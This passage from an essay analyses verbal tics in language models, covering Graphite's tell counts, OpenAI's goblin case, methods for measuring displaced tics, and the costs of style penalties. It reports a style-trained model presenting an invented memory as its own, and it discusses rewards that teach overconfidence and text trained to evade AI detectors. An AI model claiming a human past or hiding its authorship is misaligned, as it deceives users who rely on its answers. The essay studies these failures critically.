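A tic can also move from words to structure or theme. A model that stops using "a testament to" in its stories might make the same point in a closing paragraph about what the experience meant. Phrase counts would improve while the stories became more alike. The tic can also move to the attitude of the prose. Menow's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”* reports, citing the Arena analysis, that hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more common in Opus 5.5 as the em dashes disappeared, though the two changes may be unrelated.

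Finally, a habit can spread to other contexts. A developer might reward playful language only for a children's tutor and later find the same jokes in replies about tax. OpenAI's goblin problem, described below, began in a similar way.

### What changed between model releases

The largest search for unlisted tics, *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), compares commercial models using 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT and 90,000 model articles on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Druck and the two co-authors work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm with a commercial interest in machine-written web pages. But the firm has released the articles and the list of tells, so other researchers can repeat the counts.

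The human and model texts cover the same topics, and no chatbot could have influenced the human text, so the design avoids two common problems with baselines. According to TSN, each model wrote from a short summary of the human article, so the models could have picked up wording from the summaries. The results also cover only English web articles and might differ for fiction or conversation.

Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* explains that a tell is a phrase that a model uses at least twice as often as human writers do. Druck gives totals for different sets of models: nearly 13,000 tells for all nine models together, more than 7,000 for three current ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and about 3,700 for Astra alone. The number of separate habits must be much smaller, because the study counts single words as well as phrases of two and three words,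 so "genuinely" and "is genuinely" can both qualify.

In all three model families, the average strength of 11 well-known tells fell by 21% to 50%. Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, and well-known tells such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often. A rubric that listed only those tells would therefore rate Astra's prose as cleaner than a person's. But Astra uses negating phrases, such as "rather than" and "not simply", 12 times as often as the human writers.

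Many of its other tells are also new. Astra has slightly more tells than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 45% of the tells found in either model occur in both. If each model has about 3,700, there are about 5,100 in total and 2,300 are shared, so roughly 1,400 of Astra's tells (38%) don't occur in Sol. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

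The cutoff probably exaggerates this turnover. If one model uses a phrase 2.1 times as often as people do and the next uses it 1.9 times as often, the phrase counts as a tell that disappeared, though its use has barely changed. Two samples from the same model wouldn't produce identical lists either. A researcher with Graphite's data could split Sol's articles in half, make a list from each half, and measure how far below 100% the overlap falls by chance.

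A measure that doesn't need a cutoff is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares whole word distributions. If $P(w)$ is the share of word $w$ in model text, $Q(w)$ its share in human text, and $M(w)$ the average of the two, then

$$J(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The distance between two texts is zero when they use every word equally often. Clubic reports a distance from human text of 0.101 for Sol and 0.109 for Astra, so Astra's vocabulary is slightly further from human text than its predecessor's, even though its em dashes are gone.

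Claude's results are more encouraging. Graphite added Opus 5.5 to the study in October 2026, and Clubic reports these changes from Opus 5:

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 | −99% |
| Mannered-prose score, 0–100 | 16.75 | 10.57 | −37% |
| Distance from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | −19% |
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | −4% |

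Every measure improved, so new tics can't have fully cancelled out the gains. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure, and a developer who tracked only em dashes would greatly overestimate it. Opus 5.5 also has conspicuous tics of its own. It uses "this matters" 116 times as often as human writers and "looking ahead" 40 times as often.

The mannered-prose score measures how often a text uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Human articles average 6.65. Between Opus 4 and Opus 5, the score rose by 19%, while the number of tells fell from 3,746 to 2,666. This is consistent with a shift from stock phrases to a more general mannerism. The scores are weaker evidence than the phrase counts because Claude Opus 5 assigned them. It did not know who wrote each text, but a judge may overlook flourishes that it also tends to write.

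Academic work supports the broad pattern. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words in papers on 2019 topics, compared with 0.11 in the human originals. GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times, 18 times the human rate. *Beyond Via* finds that newer models have abandoned "delve" and "intricate". A study by *The Economist*, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *How to spot AI writing*, also found that chatbots no longer "delve". It compared 1.2 million words of human and model text and checked the results against other newspapers and popular novels, to avoid mistaking *The Economist*'s house style for the human norm. None of these studies repeats Graphite's full count, so the 45% figure still comes from only one source.

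All of this evidence comes from comparing releases, so it can't show that a reward item caused any of the changes. A company may change the pretraining data, example answers, rewards and system prompt between releases, and outsiders can't separate their effects. According to Menow, Anthropic says it worked on the writing quality of Opus 5.5. That makes deliberate style training plausible, but it doesn't connect a particular reward to the missing em dashes or to the phrase "this matters".

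Zamaraeva and colleagues propose that preference training causes the contrasts. Raters compare single responses, so they may reward a careful-sounding "X rather than Y" without seeing how often the model repeats it. If so, correcting one phrase would only lead the model to use another for the same purpose. The evidence is mixed. Raters and open reward models did favour "rather than", but in Tülu 3, an open model that the researchers tested after each stage of post-training, the phrase was no more common in the final model than before preference training.

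### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A developer can trace a tic to a reward by examining its own training runs, as in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, including "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had noticed a few of each. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

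The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", which had instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then looked for the reward responsible by comparing responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. A developer can run the same comparison for any suspected tic, and for each part of the reward separately.

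The Nerdy reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy prompt. But when OpenAI tracked responses with and without the prompt during training, mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in both. Responses without the prompt still had far fewer mentions because they had started from a lower level.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can spread a tic further. The reward favours some playful responses that happen to mention goblins, so goblins become more common in the rollouts. Developers then reuse some of those rollouts as example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them learns the habit regardless of the original prompt. The example answers for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, but raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also unusually common, and a search for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have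 missed them.

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress these mentions.

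The case is strong evidence that rewarding one style can create a tic and that the tic can spread beyond the prompts where that style was rewarded. It is weaker evidence about how much the reused training data contributed. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the creature examples and one without, and OpenAI reports no such experiment. The goblins came from a positive reward, but a penalty could have similar side effects if the model replaces the penalized phrase with a new one that later enters the training data.

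### A test before and after training

To measure displacement, a developer needs three models: the policy before training, the policy after training with the style items, and a control that went through the same training without them. Comparing the first two shows what changed, and the control shows how much of that change would have happened without the style items. Comparisons between releases can't separate out that part.

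#### Recounting every pattern

The developer should sample responses from all three models to the same prompts, then build a list of each model's overused patterns from scratch, using the original human baseline. Paech and colleagues' suppression rates count only the listed phrases, so they can't show whether other patterns have replaced them.

If people use a pattern $h$ times per 10,000 words and a model uses it $m$ times, the pattern's excess is $m - h$, or zero if $m$ is less than $h$. In the following invented example, a developer penalized the first two patterns. The figures are uses per 10,000 words.

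| Pattern | Human | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not X but Y" (listed) | 5 | 25 | 9 |
| "A testament to" (listed) | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| "More than X, it's Y" | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| "This matters" | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Sentences that restate the previous point | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The excess of the listed tics falls 80%, from 30 to 6, but the excess of the other three rises from 11 to 34, so the total only goes from 41 to 40. Measuring only the listed tics would suggest success, even though a reader would see almost as many overused patterns as before.

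These numbers still don't prove that the penalty caused the increase. Let $L$ be the total excess of the listed patterns and $U$ that of all the others. The share of the reduction that moved elsewhere is

$$D = \frac{U_{\text{with}} - U_{\text{without}}}{L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}}$$

where "with" and "without" refer to the two trained models. If the control ends with $L = 30$ and $U = 12$, then $D$ is 22/24, and 92% of the reduction reappeared in other patterns. If it ends with $L = 36$ and $U = 33$, then $D$ is 1/30, or 3%. In that case the rest of the reward produced nearly all of the new tics, and the penalty did reduce the total. The remedies differ too. The first result calls for broader items, while the second calls for a closer look at the quality reward.

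Random variation can make it look as though new tics have replaced old ones. A phrase that averages 10 uses per million words will often appear 7 or 13 times in a sample of that size. Developers tend to list phrases that were unusually frequent in one sample, and some of those will decline in the next sample without any training. Phrases that look new will likewise be frequent partly by chance. Developers can correct for this by splitting the responses in half, then using the first half to find patterns and the second to measure them.

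A sum of excesses also counts a use of "this matters" the same as an entire redundant sentence, and it counts overlapping phrases twice unless the developer merges them. It covers only what the developer thought to count, so the recount should include grammar, using features such as the 66 that Reinhart and colleagues counted. A judge or an editor has to mark a sample for plots, endings and other features of a whole text.

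#### Measuring overall distance

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can detect changes in words that nobody listed. It also counts underuse, which the listed excess does not. If a penalty pushes em dashes far below the human rate, the listed excess is zero, but a divergence that includes punctuation will increase.

The distance between two sets of real texts is never exactly zero, because human writers also differ from each other in word choice. To find out what distance would be human-like, a developer can split the human texts into two random halves and measure the distance between them. All the samples should be the same size, because small samples look further apart than large ones.

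The distance measure ignores word order, so it would barely change if "not X but Y" became "more than X, it's Y", which also uses only common words. Computing it for word pairs and grammatical patterns as well would catch more of the difference. Even then, it can't identify a tidy ending, and a falling distance doesn't prove that readers will like the prose better.

#### Choosing prompts outside training

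A model's habits can vary widely between settings. Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words in Graphite's articles but 15.2 in Arena's conversations. In *The Last Fingerprint*, models prompted to avoid Markdown formatting used almost no headings or bullet points, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words. A test with only one kind of prompt could easily miss a tic that had moved to another.

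The test should therefore include new prompts of the kind used in training, prompts for other kinds of writing, and ordinary requests for facts, code or advice. If a reward applied only with a certain system prompt, the developer should also test without it, because in the goblin case the tic spread to responses without the system prompt. No test prompt should mention the penalized tics.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) also counts repetition within a long conversation as evidence of a tic, so the test should include long conversations. A reassuring sentence may suit the first reply but sound automatic if the model is still repeating it in the tenth.

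The human baseline should stay the same too, because a more recent one can hide a tic. GPT-6-sol used "rather than" at a similar rate on 2019 and 2026 topics, but its overuse relative to the human baseline fell from 18-fold to about twofold.

#### Asking blind readers

Since counts can't show whether the prose has improved, the developer needs readers who don't know which model wrote each text and haven't seen the list of penalties.

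Zamaraeva and colleagues' blind annotation of 1,000 uses of "rather than" is a useful model for this kind of test. Two annotators labeled the items in random order, and each saw some items a second time without being told. One annotator gave the same label to 76% of the repeats and the other to 84%. Without the repeats, it would be hard to tell whether the annotators really disagreed or were just inconsistent.

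The labels also drifted. One annotator found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set, and reported becoming more sensitive during the work. A developer should therefore mix texts from all three models in every session. If readers judge the old model in the first week and the new one in the second, their growing sensitivity could hide a real improvement.

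Both annotators co-wrote the paper and expected the newer uses to annoy them more. A developer would do better to use outside readers, because its own staff know which tics the training targeted.

Readers should see complete responses, because the effect of a tic accumulates. If each use has an independent 10% chance of annoying a reader, a text with six uses has a 47% chance of annoying them at least once. Readers should also see several responses from the same model side by side, so repeated names and endings stand out.

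The readers can first choose whether they prefer a set from the model trained with style items or one from the control. With 200 independent choices, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a preference of 53% would be inconclusive. The readers can then mark whatever seems repetitive and describe it in their own words. If several readers independently mark something that the recount missed, the developer can add it to the count and measure it in all three models.

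## What style penalties can cost

A model can pass every test for displacement and still serve its users worse than before. Its answers may sound more certain than they are because it hedges less, and a reward for human-sounding prose can teach it to claim human experiences. Readers may stop recognizing its text as machine-written, and it may stop using devices that good writers use.

### Hedging and calibration

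A model is well calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. If 70% of the claims it calls "probably" true are true, readers can use the word to judge how likely a claim is to be true. A general penalty on hedging removes such useful qualifiers along with empty ones, such as "It may be worth noting" before an undisputed fact.

In the limitations section of the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot acknowledges that the model may overstate its certainty on ambiguous or subjective questions because the rubric prohibits disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and rewards direct, decisive answers. Yet the two penalties that Moonshot published cover opening praise and explanations of why the response is good, and neither mentions hedging. The ban on disclaimers may come from unpublished wording, or the judge may have applied the penalty for self-justification to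 self-doubt as well, even though the developers wrote no such rule.

Other instructions explicitly call for confidence. *Beacon* (2025), a study of sycophancy, includes a prompt that tells a model choosing between two responses to pick the one with "the strongest conviction". The prompt also has an "Anti-Hedging Override", to be applied with "zero tolerance". One of Dynalize's penalties applies when a counsellor uses phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark", even though that phrase invites the patient to correct a wrong guess.

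A penalty on hedging probably adds to a bias already present in the rest of the reward. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressions of certainty or doubt, and more heavily for doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar bias in five reward models. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the expression of uncertainty, a good reward model should rank them like this:

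$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, the reverse of the intended order. Their accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged. Training a policy on such a reward model can teach it to drop its hedges even if no style item mentions them.

Fein and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activation $\mathbf{h}$ of each new answer:

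$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. After the correction, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly without hedges, and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. That is close to what a developer would want, and the models' accuracy on a general benchmark did not fall significantly.

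The bias matters because people act on hedges. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual speakers saw difficult geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on emphatic openings 65% of the time and on hedged ones less often. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", even more than emphatic ones, so deleting a hedge leaves the wording that readers trust most.

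Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is right on 95% of 80 questions and on half of the other 20, and it hedges only on those 20. If readers accept 80% of plain answers and 30% of hedged ones, they accept about six wrong answers. If a style penalty removes the hedges, they accept about eleven wrong answers, along with about five more correct ones than before. Whether this is worse overall depends on how harmful a mistake is, so it would be worse in medicine but might not matter in a pub quiz.

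Rathi and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but the findings about how readers react probably still hold. The same readers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so a list of empty hedges written for English may not work in translation.

Expressing more uncertainty doesn't always help users, either. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty. Marking it token by token made users agree with the AI more often, while a single rating for the whole output lowered users' confidence in their own answers. The experiment tested visual cues, not hedges in prose, but the results suggest that a model can express doubt without helping users find its mistakes.

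Moonshot replies that later versions of the rubric may treat calibrated uncertainty with more nuance. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* offers a stronger defence, arguing that a few tightly defined rules leave less room for reward hacking and noting that Kimi K2 led a creative-writing leaderboard at the time. The ranking can't show how much the rubric contributed, though. The defence also works better for fiction, where a narrator rarely needs disclaimers, than for advice.

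A developer can narrow the penalty so that it covers only empty hedges:

> Find each phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "arguably" or "I could be wrong". Count it only if the claim is well established and the response gives no reason to doubt it. Do not count a phrase that marks a guess, a disputed point or something the writer has no way to check. If you are unsure whether the claim is established, do not count the phrase. Quote every phrase you count.

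A rubric item against needless hedging should penalize "It may be worth noting that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude," but not "This may be a chanterelle, but from a description alone I can't rule out the poisonous jack-o'-lantern." A search for "may" would flag both.

"The capital of Kiribati is probably Tarawa" is a hard case for a judge that penalizes needless hedges. The fact is well established, so the judge would count "probably" as needless. But if the policy gets the answer right only half the time, the hedge reflects real uncertainty, which the judge can't detect from one response. If 16 rollouts for the same prompt give several different capitals, the developer can turn off the hedging penalty for that group. This won't catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

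For questions with known answers, a developer can score the hedge directly. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, released a set of hedging expressions that people had rated for confidence, and a cheap tool that converts hedges into scores. If the wording expresses confidence $q$, and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward can subtract

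$$(q - z)^2$$

Suppose the scoring rule treats "probably" as 70% confidence and a plain statement as 98%. On questions the model gets right 70% of the time, "probably" loses 0.21 on average and the plain statement loses 0.29. On questions it gets right 98% of the time, "probably" loses 0.10 and the plain statement loses 0.02. The rule therefore favours informative hedges and discourages empty ones. Some evidence suggests that this general kind of training can work. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Eikema and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to make models' hedges match their uncertainty better.

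### Human-sounding prose and honesty

Huang and colleagues list greater "human-likeness" among the benefits of Rubicon's style training. But when asked directly about its life, the trained model told the mountain story as its own memory. The reasoning text before the answer includes remarks that the user may be looking for a personal story and that the answer needs "a specific scenario", which suggests that the model treated the question as a request for a story. The published answer gives no indication that the story is invented.

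The rubric encourages this because one criterion rewards insights that emerge from "lived experience", which an assistant speaking for itself would have to make up. The judge's template has fields for the question and the answer, but not for whether the user wanted fiction.

Moonshot's rubric could also discourage an honest answer. It requires the model to handle "personal-analogy queries gracefully" but doesn't specify whether an invented memory counts as graceful. A judge could penalize "I'm an AI, so I never had a childhood" as a comment on "the nature of the interaction itself", which the rubric marks down, and might also treat it as a banned disclaimer.

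The best defence of Rubicon is that the rubric is called "Plain Narrative", so the question may have been intended as a writing exercise. Many people who ask a chatbot about its life know that it is a program and would rather have a good story than a disclaimer. This defence is less convincing when the user relies on the answer. Someone who asks a counselling model whether it has ever lost a parent may decide how much to confide based on the reply.

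To distinguish fiction from a false claim, the judge needs the whole conversation, including any system prompt, and a rule about who is speaking.

| What the user writes | Who is speaking | An invented past is |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a first-person story about a dangerous climb." | A narrator | Fine |
| "You are Ana, a retired climber. When did you feel most alive?" | A character the user created | Fine |
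| "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" | The assistant | A fault |
| "Let's stop the story. Are you a real person?" | The assistant | A fault |

An item based on this table could read:

> The fault is present when the assistant, speaking for itself and not as a character in fiction the user requested, claims or clearly implies that it has a body, a family, a childhood or memories of a life. If the user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person, the assistant counts as speaking for itself, whatever role it has been playing.

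A company's system prompt might give the assistant a human name and life story without the user's knowledge. This item would still count the invented past as a fault, because the user didn't ask for fiction.

An honest answer can still be plain and warm: "I don't have a life to choose from. People often mention small things, like the first cold swim of the year. What would yours be?" This answer has the short sentences and physical detail that Rubicon's rubric asks for. The developer can therefore reward the prose and veto answers that make the false claim, which is always wrong when the assistant speaks for itself.

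Rubicon's published samples don't show how often the model invents a past for itself. A developer could measure this by asking the model a few hundred direct questions about its life, with no request for fiction, before and after training. The questions should be asked during ordinary assistance as well as chat, because OpenAI found that a reward for one personality also increased mentions of goblins outside that personality.

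### Harder to recognize

Style training removes the signs of machine writing that ordinary readers know best, but software can use many others. In Druck's data, Claude Opus 5.5 had almost stopped using em dashes but had nearly as many tells as its predecessor. A program that compares the whole vocabulary would therefore still have most of its evidence, even though a reader who looks for em dashes would have almost none. This is an inference from word counts, and a direct test would give the same detectors and blind readers text from a model trained with the style items and from a control.

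One view is that removing these tics harms readers, who may want to know whether a person wrote a product review, a job application or a message from a stranger. If no one tells them, a tic may be their only clue. Mustafa Ocal, who researches the detection of machine-written résumés, wonders in an interview for *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) whether the em dash serves AI companies as a kind of watermark that advertises how popular their products are. He calls this only a theory, and GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, is evidence against it because it uses em dashes far less often than people do.

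Others argue that tics make a bad label for AI writing because people have them too. In May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI after it put an em dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The interview doesn't establish whether a person or AI wrote the post. The sentence with the dash also had the form "This isn't just X, it's Y", so the accusers may have been reacting to more than punctuation, but a human copywriter could easily have written it.

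Suppose half of all posts are machine-written, and em dashes appear in 60% of those and in 20% of human posts. If a reader flags every post with an em dash as AI, 75% of the flagged posts are machine-written. If style training then cuts the rate of em dashes in machine posts to 5%, only 20% of the flagged posts are machine-written. The reader now catches few machine posts but wrongly flags as many human posts as before, so human writers benefit only once readers stop treating em dashes as a sign of AI.

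Disclosure is therefore a better safeguard than bad prose. A publisher can label the text, or a developer can add a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that software can detect but readers don't notice. Neither method relies on verbal tics, but people can remove a label, and paraphrasing can weaken a watermark.

A penalty for over-explaining improves the text for readers, even if it also removes a clue that a machine wrote it. But if a developer rewards text for fooling a detector, the model is trained directly to hide that a machine wrote the text, and the prose may not improve.

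### A narrower range of styles

The em dash has become awkward for human writers too. Ocal reports that writers complain, "AI copied me, not the other way around." A colleague of his refuses to change his style just because AI exists.

Ocal also believes that forbidding the dash can leave a model's prose "a bit flatter", because it steers the model away from its most probable wording. Drucker's interview gives no measurements to support this. The training method may matter more, since FTPO preserved lexical diversity much better than DPO did in *Antislop*. However, these methods suppress listed phrases, and a rubric penalty on a broad fault such as ornate writing could affect much more of the prose.

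Correcting a bias in a reward model can go too far. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, so developers curated their training data to remove that preference. To test the result, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a concise correct one of about 170 words, a verbose correct one of about 480, and an incorrect one of about 180. A reward model should choose the correct answer equally often, whatever its length. An older model favoured the verbose answers, while several newer ones were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was long.

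A penalty on metaphor could likewise make a dull story score higher than a better one with more imagery. A developer can check for this by scoring pairs of texts in which the better one contains the penalized device. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models give text higher or lower scores for resembling the style of particular language models, and their simple correction didn't work well on that bias. A reward model can therefore push the policy towards one style even when the rubric has no style item.

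Some of Dynalize's story penalties cover devices that good writers use. Judging by the penalties' titles, these devices include repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain, using the story's world as a metaphor for emotion, and ending with a twist that reveals hidden heroism. Baldo and colleagues tell the proposer to word each penalty narrowly enough that a good response won't trigger it. But a title such as "World-as-metaphor for human emotion" could describe much serious fiction, and each penalty lowers a story's reward however well the writer uses the device.

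The strongest reply is that the policy's range was narrower without penalties, when nearly every story contained "galactic". Avoiding that may justify discouraging a few legitimate devices. The benchmark can't settle the question because its judge scores each story separately and doesn't measure how much the stories differ.

Rubicon's rubric for plain narration rewards short sentences and restrained emotion, which suit a memoir but would spoil most wedding toasts. Huang and colleagues have over 10,000 rubrics and tie some of them to particular tasks, so they can limit this one to requests that call for it. A developer who applies a single list of style items to every prompt can't limit them this way.

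A model can match the average human rate of a construction without varying it by genre as people do. By Boggia's counts, human writers use "not X but Y" about 14 times as often in argument as in encyclopedia articles. If a model used it at the average human rate everywhere, that rate would suit only fiction and informal answers.

People also differ within a genre. Suppose half of all columnists never use em dashes and the other half use six per 1,000 words. A policy that always uses three has the right average, but it writes like neither group. The standard deviation is three for the columnists and zero for the policy. To detect this loss of variety, a developer should compare each feature's spread across responses with its spread across human texts of the same length, one genre at a time.
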